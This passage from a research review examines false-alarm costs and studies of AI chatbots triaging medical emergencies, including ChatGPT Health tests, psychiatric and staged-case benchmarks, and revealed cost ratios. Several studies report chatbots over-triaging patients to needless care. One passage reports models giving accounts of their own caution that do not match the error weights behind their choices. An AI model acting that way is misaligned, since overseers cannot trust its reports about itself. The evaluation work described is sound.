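Students in laboratories have little to lose, and they see far more alarms than a parent does. In Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler's study, each student received 200 signals in one session, half of the pictures contained the target, and students lost ten points for either kind of error. Outside the laboratory, dangers are much rarer and the two errors are seldom equally bad. The experiments show how people can respond to unreliable alarms, but their percentages can't be applied to other settings.

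### Tornado and browser warnings

Tornado warnings are closer to an assistant's advice because they reach ordinary people who may have to act within minutes. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different false-alarm rates, using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12–29% higher and expected injuries were 14–32% higher.

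This is among the strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect, because it concerns deaths and injuries rather than what people say they would do. Simmons and Sutter also estimated that false alarms affected casualties about as much as warning time did. They concluded that forecasters probably couldn't save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes. But they didn't observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Places with more false alarms may also differ in housing, shelter or the kinds of storm they get, and statistical adjustments may not fully account for those differences.

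Survey evidence is mixed on whether false tornado alarms make people less likely to protect themselves. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But the actual false-alarm rate did not predict residents' estimates of it, which makes it harder to attribute the result to a conscious loss of trust. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter.

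In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn again used the road-salting game, varying how often a computer recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance or decisions, but giving people the probability of freezing improved both. If a forecaster can't make false alarms much rarer without missing real storms, explaining the risk may therefore help more than slightly changing the threshold for warning.

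Browser warnings show how much it can matter how a warning is presented. Browsers warn users when they can't confirm that a connection to a website is secure, often because the site's owner has made a harmless mistake. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million browser warnings of several kinds. Users clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a third of Firefox's. Design can't explain the whole gap, because the two browsers have different users and handled repeated warnings differently, but general weariness with warnings is a poor explanation for such a large difference.

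Google's researchers later redesigned Chrome's warning. Felt and colleagues (2015) reported in *Improving SSL Warnings* that nearly 30% more users chose the safe option, mainly because the new page made it more prominent. Users still understood the threat poorly. A design like this can restore compliance without giving people a better reason to comply, and it will make them obey both true and false alarms more often.

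### What carries over to a chatbot

Few experiments, even in 2025 and 2026, have tested whether people heed a chatbot less after it has warned them without cause. Any estimate must therefore rely on evidence about alarms that work quite differently.

The midnight parent may ask about a fever a few times a year, while a nurse can hear hundreds of alarms in a shift, so overload is unlikely to make the parent ignore an urgent warning. She could still lose trust after one wasted night. But she can't learn much from two or three warnings about how reliable they are, and her reaction may depend more on how the doctor treated her than on the assistant's record.

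An assistant also gives routine warnings. Someone who uses it every day may see a suggestion to consult a professional at the end of hundreds of harmless answers. These suggestions resemble the repeated reminders that Ancker and colleagues studied, because they tell the reader nothing new. The junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described failing to notice some alerts and using mental shortcuts to deal with others. A user might likewise learn to skip the last paragraph, and then miss one that says to call an ambulance. If so, an assistant could help users notice urgent warnings by putting them at the start of an answer and by leaving routine cautions out of answers that don't need them.

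A chatbot can also give its reasons, which most alarms can't. If it tells the parent to go because the child is hard to wake, the parent can try waking the child again, much as Dixon's students could look at the gauge. She may then ignore a warning based on a misunderstanding and still act on one that fits what she sees. Reasons are less useful when the user can't check them. Few people can judge whether chest pain comes from the heart, and a fluent explanation may persuade them to act on a poor warning. The assistant would then keep their trust but send them on more needless trips.

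People who lose trust in a chatbot can stop using it, whereas nurses usually have to keep using their monitors, so the records show their slower responses. A company that studied only its remaining users might find that they still followed most warnings, because the people most annoyed by false alarms had left. It would also need to count people who stopped asking about their health, and ideally find out where they went for advice instead.

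A better test would randomly give some users an assistant with a lower warning threshold and follow everyone for months. It would compare how often each group acted on later warnings that proved correct, as Ray and colleagues' definition requires, and how often it accepted correct reassurance. It would also record what happened to the users, which is rare even in studies of hospital alerts. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes.

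Without such a test, nobody can say how much a false alarm reduces attention to later warnings. In an earlier example, one more false alarm made the parent five percentage points less likely to act on the next correct warning, which was enough to double her threshold. That figure was an assumption, and the true one could be close to zero for someone who asks rarely and gets a clear reason each time. It could be larger for someone who sees a caution under every answer, and those cautions may reduce attention more than the urgent warnings do.

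## Which way current assistants err when danger is uncertain

False alarms can wear out users' trust only if they are frequent, so it matters which error today's assistants make more often. Researchers usually test this by describing invented patients to a model and comparing its advice with what doctors think each case needs. An assistant can under-triage, advising less urgent care than a case needs, or over-triage, advising more. Most of the recent tests have found more over-triage, but a widely reported one from early 2026 found that a popular assistant under-triaged about half of emergencies.

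### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within weeks the company reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it in January for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results and vital signs.

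That made 60 vignettes, or short descriptions of a patient. The researchers sent each one 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced barriers to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. For each of the 960 messages, the assistant had to choose one of four answers: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three doctors had already decided the right answers using published guidelines. They accepted two neighbouring answers for half of the vignettes. The main results come from the other half, which had only one right answer.

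The assistant erred in both directions. It told about 52% of the emergency patients to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, and it told about 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to seek care. It did best on cases of middling urgency. Telling such an assistant to lean toward alarm would help the emergency patients but send even more of those who could have stayed at home to a doctor.

The 52% miss rate comes from only four vignettes, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), which produced 33 misses in 64 responses. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. One reviewer complained, in the study's published *Peer Review File*, that changing details such as race barely affected the answers, so 960 responses didn't amount to 960 separate tests. The researchers then tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis,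 and the assistant got all 128 responses right. Including those responses would lower the miss rate to 17%, although OpenAI may have changed the model in the two and a half weeks between the tests.

In the asthma case, the assistant noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but then argued that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the assistant recognises emergencies with classic signs but does worse when the danger depends on how the illness is likely to progress. That is plausible, though two illnesses are too few to establish it.

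The rate of false alarms depended heavily on what the assistant was told. When patients who could stay at home gave only their symptoms, it over-triaged them in 95% of responses, compared with 34% when the message included test results and other findings. The midnight parent is more like the first group, since she has a thermometer but no blood results. But the doctors' answer was the same for both versions of each case. An adviser should be more careful without reassuring results, so some of that 95% may have been reasonable caution.

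Relatives' comments had a smaller effect than the study's summary suggests. They made the advice less stable, but there is little sign that they made it much more dangerous. In vignettes with two acceptable answers, 13.3% of responses differed from the usual one when a comment played the symptoms down, compared with 3.3% without the comment. Of the 40 changes that the researchers recorded, just 21 were toward less urgent care, and only 3 of the 480 responses to these vignettes recommended less urgent care than the doctors accepted. The comments had no significant effect when there was one right answer.

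ChatGPT Health also has a banner that links to a suicide crisis line. In a follow-up test with 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four. It appeared in 23 of 32 responses to a patient who had no method in mind, but in only one of six vignettes in which patients had thought of an overdose. Lowering the banner's threshold wouldn't fix this, because the system seems to rank some more dangerous cases below less dangerous ones.

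According to Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*, OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company keeps updating the model. The objection about typical use is worth testing, because few users ask the model to answer with one of four letters.

### The same patients in a different format

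The original prompt also told the assistant to use only the information in the message and to choose an answer even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) sent the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. They left out the variations in race, sex, access to care and relatives' comments. When a model answered in its own words, two language models converted its main recommendation to the four-point scale.

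| Message | Form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged | Right answers, all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter, with explanation | 17% | 82% |
| Original wording, no answer instructions | Free text | 35% | 81% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% | 79% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Letter only | 21% | 84% |

The emergency column again covers only the two asthma and two diabetes vignettes. Every free-text "miss" on the rewritten messages was advice to see someone the same day, although free-text answers appear far more dangerous than letter answers on these vignettes. The scale has no step between "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the judges scored same-day advice as "within 24–48 hours". For example, when the diabetic patient had no test results, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen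 that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't measure them.

About 60% of the free-text answers to the rewritten vignettes recommended more urgent care under conditions the patient could check or report, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. Scoring conditional advice as a flat instruction to wait a day or two makes it seem worse than it is. The test stopped after one answer, so nobody yet knows what these models would have advised after the patient replied.

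Both the 17% and 50% rates could be accurate. The models wrote a new answer for each format, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the advice may have changed along with the scoring. An earlier part of the same study found the opposite effect in three models on an asthma case the researchers had written themselves. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in 0–24% of trials when they had to pick a letter, but every time in free text. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

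In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of triage failures in the internal activity of three smaller models. A simple classifier could use a model's activity while it read a case to tell almost perfectly whether the case might need emergency care, whichever answer format followed. The signal was weaker when the model chose a multiple-choice letter. A model may therefore represent the danger internally and still pick the wrong option. Multiple choice lowered accuracy in the smallest model and raised it in a larger one from the same family, so researchers can't correct for the format by adding a fixed amount to every score.

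Format can't explain all of ChatGPT Health's misses. Given the original prompt for the asthma vignette with test results, all six models chose the emergency department every time, but ChatGPT Health answered "24–48 hours" to the same message. A product can behave differently from other companies' models, or even from the models its own maker sells to developers.

The right answer for the asthma patient is also disputed. A doctor who audited the free-text answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't agree that the patient had to go to an emergency department at once. If that doctor is right, most of the 33 missed emergencies weren't emergencies. But this is one doctor's opinion against the shared opinion of three, and raised carbon dioxide during an asthma attack is a warning sign.

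### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

In a larger test, chatbots leaned toward alarm, which ChatGPT Health did not do in emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, wrote 112 vignettes about problems such as psychosis, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, spread evenly over four levels of urgency. Each chatbot received all the facts it needed in a long message. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a health assistant, but the 15 chatbots came from other companies.

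The chatbots gave advice that was not urgent enough in 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). They made 786 errors in total, and in the other 763 (97%) the advice was too urgent. None of their more than 800 responses to cases in the middle of the scale was less urgent than the case needed.

| What the case needed | Right | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
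| Self-care or routine follow-up | 46.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Assessment within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24–48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Immediate assessment | 94.4% | – | 5.5% |

(The last row doesn't add up to 100% because the averages give slightly different weights to the responses.)

The missed emergencies resemble the asthma case. The chatbots often identified that a patient was deteriorating badly, but advised assessment within 24–48 hours because the patient wasn't violent or actively suicidal. They seem to have required a textbook sign before treating a case as an emergency.

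Weilnhammer and colleagues found evidence that much of the error came from thresholds set too low rather than from poor discrimination. The chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency, even though their average accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.8%. In statistical models that separated the two causes, thresholds explained most of the difference between chatbots. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more, as expected if they differed mainly in how low their thresholds were.

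The researchers then tried correcting the thresholds. For each chatbot, they worked out a rule for translating its labels, which might turn "within 24–48 hours" into "within a week". They fitted the rule to one set of messages and applied it to a second set, which a different model had written about the same patients. Accuracy improved and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before, which suggests that they could tell the cases apart. But because the patients were the same, the test doesn't show that the rules would work on new ones.

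Relabelling also can't distinguish an emergency from a case that could wait a day if the chatbot says "now" to both. To keep catching emergencies, the rule has to leave "now" unchanged, so most of the improvement must have come from less urgent cases. Cutting needless emergency warnings would require a finer measure, such as a well-calibrated probability. The chatbots' own confidence ratings were little help because 95.6% of them were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies.

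Results changed little when the chatbots wrote a one-sentence recommendation without seeing the four levels. They caught 96.2% of emergencies and over-triaged 39.6% of all cases. Free text seemed to increase misses in the replication of the ChatGPT Health test, where the models could write long conditional plans. The format may have mattered less here because a single sentence leaves less room for such plans.

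### Advice before the facts are in

Real users rarely supply every relevant fact in their first message. In CARE-BENCH, a test by Hua and colleagues, each case is revealed in stages, and the model must choose the next step from the information given so far. The right step may be to ask a question, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or send the patient for urgent care. The researchers tested 11 models at 269 of these decision points, first with only the patient's words and then with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do. Without the instruction, over-triage ranged from 7.1% to 44.6% and under-triage from 4.5% to 56.5%.

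| Model | Over-triage, no instruction | Over-triage, with instruction | Under-triage, no instruction | Under-triage, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 44.2% | 33.1% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4% | 21.2% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.9% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 4.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.0% | 29.7% | 29.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 7.1% | 11.2% | 56.5% | 42.8% |

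The same instruction made GPT-5.5 more cautious and Claude Haiku 4.5 less cautious, so a company can't assume that adding "be safe" to its prompt will make its assistant miss fewer dangers. Mistral Large 3 cut its under-triage by 20 percentage points with almost no increase in over-triage. The instruction seems to have helped it commit to a recommendation.

Much of the over-triage was premature advice. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Most often they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. This mistake can also lead a model to miss a danger. If a parent writes only that her child has a fever, a model that tells her to book an appointment hasn't found out whether the child is hard to wake.

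The exact percentages are less certain. Another model, GPT-5.5, assigned each answer to one of the four steps, and two human reviewers agreed with its choices 95% and 85% of the time. The researchers also limited answers to about 225 words, which may have penalised models that put their recommendation last. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap between Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash Lite, but they are a good reason not to rank models with similar scores.

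Doctors also make both kinds of error, so they are a useful comparison. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten doctors and five models whether patients could look after themselves, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did. The models, which included GPT-4o, were fairly old, and the scoring favoured the doctors because their majority vote set the right answers. Even so, GPT-4o matched the majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors did (90.5%).

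The tone of a message affected the models more than the doctors. When the researchers rewrote patients' messages in a more emotional or colloquial style, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. Some rewrites may have changed the medical content, so the researchers also checked only the cases where the doctors' majority view stayed the same. In those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points across all types of rewriting, and two other models' accuracy fell by 13 or more. An anxious parent and a calm one with equally ill children may therefore get different advice.

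A test of complete medical recommendations seems to contradict all this, because omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors (*No-Harm-Jury*, 2026). The paper summarises the results for 20 language models and four medical search tools on *First, do NOHARM* (2025), for which 29 doctors judged whether each possible action in 100 consultation cases and 1,000 altered versions would help or harm the patient. Up to 24.6% of cases drew recommendations that could cause severe harm.

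These figures aren't rates of under-triage, because the cases were questions from one doctor to another, and a model could identify a patient as in danger but omit a necessary test. Counting only severe errors also gives more weight to omissions, since an unnecessary appointment seldom does severe harm. An assistant can raise false alarms far more often than it misses dangers, and the missed dangers can still cause most of the serious harm.

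### Designs that reduce errors

Two projects have tried to improve triage by using clinicians' rules to make the decision and a language model only to interpret what the patient wrote. Noora Health, a non-profit in India, runs a WhatsApp service through which nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month, mostly about pregnancy and newborns. Its first system gave a model a list of danger signs and asked it whether each message described an emergency. The staff had tuned the system to avoid missing emergencies, and the resulting false alarms burdened the nurses.

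In the new system, the model only translates the message and picks out symptoms and details such as the stage of pregnancy. A set of 231 clinician-written rules then decides whether to flag the message. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) compares the two systems on 427 real messages, 147 of which described emergencies. The share of emergencies caught rose from 56.5% to 81.0%, while the share of flags that were correct fell from 65.4% to 62.0%.

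Under the new rules, the number of patients whose emergencies were missed in this test fell from 64 to 28, while the number of false alarms rose from 44 to 73. Finding 36 more emergencies for 29 more false alarms is an excellent trade for anyone who thinks a miss is worse. The new rules did much better than flagging more messages at random, which would have caught only about eight more emergencies for the same number of extra false alarms.

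The figures from the live service also don't show whether false alarms fell there. Since June 2026 the new system has handled 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms and didn't report more missed emergencies than before. Jagga and colleagues don't say what share of the old system's flags nurses marked as false. In the test, clinicians judged 38% of the new system's flags to be false, so busy nurses probably don't mark every false alarm.

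The clearer evidence that design can cut false alarms comes from a system for telephone triage. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the guidelines that nurses use on such calls. The model picks one of 314 guidelines to suit the complaint, then answers its yes-or-no questions. These are in order of urgency, and the first "yes" determines the advice. On 566 invented cases, GPT-5.2 alone over-triaged 44% and under-triaged 10%. With the guidelines, it over-triaged 2% and under-triaged 4%. It did almost as well when it simply read the right guideline and made its own decision, over-triaging 4% and under-triaging 5%.

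So the same model can raise far fewer false alarms and also miss fewer dangers. Much of its original error may have come from lacking the thresholds nurses use. But the people who wrote the guidelines also wrote the cases, and built each case to test one question in a guideline. On two outside sets of vignettes, the system's accuracy was only 41% and 58%, partly because those descriptions left out facts needed to answer the guidelines' questions. The system also treats anything the message doesn't mention as absent. That may be acceptable for a nurse's notes, but it would be risky for a message from a parent who doesn't know to mention a child's breathing rate.

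A simpler change may help too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues instructed models to consider how serious an illness may be separately from how soon the patient must be seen. GPT-5.3 Instant then reached 90.0% accuracy on the 60 vignettes, up from 74.2% in free text without the instruction. That result comes from a single run, but the distinction makes sense because suspected cancer is serious and can usually wait a few days for an appointment, while a severe nosebleed may be less serious but can't wait.

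### Why the tests disagree

Some of the disagreement is real, because assistants differ. Without the added instruction, Gemini Pro under-triaged more than twelve times as often as Gemini Flash Lite in CARE-BENCH, though both answered the same messages and the same judge scored them. On the ChatGPT Health vignettes, Weilnhammer and colleagues report that the medical tool OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, compared with 52% for ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence's misses all came from messages that gave only symptoms. A result for one assistant is therefore weak evidence about another, and may not hold for the same assistant after an update.

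The miss rate for the same answers can change with the scoring method. The 5.5% in the psychiatric test is based on the urgency levels the researchers assigned when they created the vignettes. They also asked 50 clinicians to rate the vignettes, and the miss rate rises to 8.1% when only vignettes that at least 75% of the raters put at the highest level count as emergencies. Two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed only 63% of the time on average, and least often in the middle of the scale, where the chatbots also did worst. Some of the apparent errors there reflect ordinary disagreement about when a patient needs to be seen.

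The mix of cases affects a test's score just as much. Six models reached 89% accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%. The models confused the milder cases more often, so a test with more of them would probably have given a lower score.

The psychiatric test had as many emergencies as cases that needed attention within 24–48 hours. The chatbots recommended immediate assessment for 94.4% of the emergencies and 47.6% of the less urgent cases, so about two thirds of those recommendations were right. If the less urgent cases were ten times as common among real users, only about one in six would be right, even if the chatbots behaved the same way. How common false alarms are in practice therefore can't be inferred from a benchmark's error rates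 alone.

All these results concern medicine, so they don't show which way the same assistants err when someone asks about a suspicious email or an online romance. The answer could well be different, because scams, unlike illnesses, are designed to look harmless. An assistant that sends too many people to hospital might still tell someone that a well-written scam is safe.

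## Whether a consistent weighing of errors lies behind an assistant's advice

The error rates in these tests don't show why an assistant told a patient to go to hospital. It may have overestimated the risk or had a low threshold for warning. Or it may have had no consistent rule, so that a slightly different message would have led to the opposite advice. The remedy depends on the cause, because an instruction to weigh misses more heavily only works if the model weighs errors at all. Economists have long inferred what people value from their choices. Researchers now use the same method to look for a single weighting of misses against false alarms that accounts for a model's decisions.

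### Recovering a cost ratio from choices

The researchers describe a case to the model and ask how likely the danger is, without mentioning any decision. In a separate conversation, they give the same description and ask only what to do. After hundreds of cases, they can see how the decisions change as the stated probability rises. The model's warning threshold is the probability at which it is equally likely to warn or reassure. If that threshold is t, the revealed cost ratio is (1 − t) / t.

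Choices are noisy, so the researchers fit a logistic curve instead of looking for a sharp cutoff. With c_FN and c_FP again standing for the costs of a missed danger and a false alarm, the curve assumes that

log odds of warning = p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP

The right-hand side is the expected cost of reassuring minus the expected cost of warning. Suppose a model assesses 500 invented cases of children with fevers, 100 at each of five stated levels of risk.

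| Stated chance of serious infection | Children sent to hospital |
|---|---|
| 2% | 17 of 100 |
| 5% | 27 of 100 |
| 10% | 50 of 100 |
| 20% | 88 of 100 |
| 30% | 98 of 100 |

Costs of 18 for a miss and 2 for a false alarm fit these choices. At a stated risk of 20%, the log odds of sending the child in are 0.2 × 18 − 0.8 × 2 = 2, which is a probability of 88%. The revealed cost ratio is therefore 9:1, which puts the threshold where the model changes its advice at 10%. Costs of 90 and 10 would give the same ratio but a much steeper curve, so the model would change its advice more reliably, sending in fewer than one in 100 of the children at 5% and nearly all of those at 20%.

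Researchers also count how many decisions match the rule the ratio implies. Here the rule is to go at 10% or more, and 392 of the 500 decisions (78%) follow it.

The method assumes that the model acts on the probability it gives. If it gives 5% but acts as though the odds were three times higher, the fitted ratio will be three times too high, and an exaggerated estimate will look like a strong aversion to misses. The method also assumes the same ratio for every case. Missing meningitis is much worse than missing a bladder infection, so a model that sensibly treated them differently would look inconsistent.

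Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the first assumption. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and the party game Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf. Some questions asked how likely something was and others asked for a decision. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the rest, ranking cases correctly about 80–95% of the time. One stated probability had more than 90% of that predictive power in the best models but much less in weak ones, so a revealed cost ratio means more for a strong model.

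### What models do and what they report

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and colic in crying infants. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, which they counted as separate models. Each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision, so the researchers also fitted a penalty for deferring. They then asked each model how serious the errors were relative to each other, once for the task in general and again for particular patients.

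The table gives the share of decisions that each set of costs explains. For the last column, the decision prompt included the probability the model had stated earlier.

| Model | Fitted costs | Model's own costs, in general | Model's own costs, per patient | Fitted costs, with probability shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% | 100.0% |
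| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% | 85.0% |

Error weights fitted to the models' choices explained 61–82% of the ordinary decisions, while the weights the models reported explained only 24–60%. All the models tended to report a higher weight for misses, relative to false alarms, than their choices implied. A hospital that asked one of them how cautious it was would probably have concluded that it was more averse to misses than it was.

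The comparison favours the fitted costs somewhat, because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. The researchers also asked what the costs *should* be, so a model's answer may describe a good policy for a hospital rather than the policy behind its own choices. Even then, a user can't learn from that answer which policy the model follows.

Some of the agreement in the first column also means little. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time. A near-zero penalty for deferring explains that behaviour but doesn't show how the model would weigh a miss against a false alarm. This is probably why fitted penalties explained 98.6% of GPT-5's diabetes decisions at minimal reasoning, while its own figures explained none.

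When the researchers added random noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10%, the median fitted ratios changed by at most 2.5%. Careless reporting is therefore unlikely to be a problem, but this test doesn't rule out a consistent gap between the risk a model states and the risk it acts on.

Showing models their own probabilities made their decisions more consistent, but it also changed how they weighed errors, because they deferred less. Giving them the correct probabilities had a similar side effect. Yamin, Tang and colleagues predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if it used the better number and kept the same weighing of errors. Models predicted to improve more tended to improve slightly less (a correlation of −0.26). When the researchers allowed for the change in the fitted weighing, the correlation rose to 0.75. A developer who connects an assistant to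 an accurate risk calculator may therefore change how cautious it is without meaning to.

The researchers also told the models which costs to use. The fitted ratios usually moved toward the stated ones, though often too little or too far. GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1's did so more often than GPT-5's at either reasoning level. A clinic that asked such a model to be more cautious could therefore have received less cautious advice. These reversals affected the ratio of misses to false alarms more than the cost of deferring.

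### Default ratios on the ChatGPT Health cases

Newer models follow stated ratios better. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues reused the cases in which ChatGPT Health had missed about half of the emergencies. They tested two models each from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families at three reasoning levels, 18 configurations in all. Each model gave the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, answered yes or no on whether the patient should go to the emergency department now. The researchers repeated the second query with seven stated ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, for how bad a missed emergency was relative to a needless visit.

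With high reasoning, the models distinguished emergencies from other cases well. Given one of each at random, they assigned the higher probability to the emergency 95–99% of the time. The figure was 88–94% on a wider set that added textbook emergencies and cases in which doctors weren't sure whether the patient needed an emergency department or a prompt appointment. The wider set's result is more informative because only four of the original vignettes were clear emergencies.

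When the prompt stated no priority, every configuration gave more weight to misses than to false alarms, but the ratio of the two weights varied widely and changed with the reasoning level. A company that lowers the reasoning setting to save money may therefore also change how many people its assistant sends to hospital. A single ratio generally explained 80–100% of a configuration's decisions. That is a higher share than for the older models, but the test was also easier because the models couldn't defer and many of the patients were probably not close calls.

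GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning barely adjusted, whatever ratio the prompt gave. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios.

The dampening in the Claude models has some merit, since many people would want an assistant to resist a prompt that makes a needless visit ten times as bad as a missed emergency. But the Claude models also adjusted too little when the prompt made a miss 100 times as bad, so the pattern isn't simply a safeguard against reckless instructions. A clinic with an unusual but sound reason for an extreme ratio would have to check what ratio the assistant actually applied.

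These prompts set the task up as a calculation, with a numerical cost for each error, a statement that the model had training in decision analysis, and an instruction to minimise the expected cost. The results therefore show what a model can do with a precise instruction, and a vague one may work less well. In the CARE-BENCH test described earlier, a short instruction that included being safe made one model miss more dangers.

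Yamin, Kelly and colleagues argue that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from its priorities and not from a failure to recognise emergencies. The product reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told that model that a miss was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in needless visits. But an adviser that moves along its ROC curve to catch more emergencies usually raises more false alarms too. The lack of any increase here means that the model started below the curve, so its original decisions hadn't made full use of its own probabilities.

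The researchers acknowledge this gap. Even at the product's own false-alarm rate, GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed it to catch more emergencies, and they suggest that the product may not have followed any single ratio. They couldn't test the product itself because OpenAI no longer offers that version and hasn't disclosed its instructions or safeguards. The published answers resembled GPT-5-mini's more than any other model's, which supports the comparison but doesn't show what went wrong.

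### Stated risks that are too high or too low

A revealed cost ratio can look safe even when the advice is dangerous, because it is calculated from the model's decisions and its own probabilities. Suppose a model warns whenever it estimates a risk of at least 5%, which implies a ratio of 19:1. If it estimates 3% for patients whose true risk is 40%, it will reassure all of them. The ratio will still be 19:1, because the error is in the model's calibration.

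This is a practical worry, since most of the models in the triage study were poorly calibrated. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues propose choosing the threshold from cases that a hospital's doctors have reviewed. Suppose the doctors consider a missed emergency five times as bad as a false alarm, which means warning when the true risk is at least 16.7%. If about 16.7% of the patients to whom the model assigns a 40% risk turn out to need emergency care, the hospital should set the model's threshold at 40%.

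*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) distinguishes inflated probabilities, which this remedy of a new threshold can make up for, from a wrong ranking, which it can't. In a chat assistant, a new threshold also corrects the advice without changing the probability shown, so a parent who reads an inflated "40%" will be misled even if the recommendation beside it is right. The hospital would also need to check the threshold again whenever the developer updated the model or the mix of patients changed.

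### Costs that a model registers but does not use

A model that doesn't follow a stated cost ratio may have failed to encode it, or may have encoded it but not applied it. To find out which, Liu and colleagues examined the internal workings of four older open-weight models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each model classified the diabetes risk of 768 women as high or low, based on descriptions of them. The prompts gave 11 cost ratios from 1:20 to 20:1, in three equivalent wordings.

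Simple classifiers could read a patient's risk from the models' internal activity about as accurately as standard statistical methods predict diabetes from the patient data. They could also tell whether the prompt had made misses or false alarms the worse error. In the early layers this proves little, because the two kinds of prompt contain different words. But the classifiers could still tell them apart in deeper layers, around where the decision began to form.

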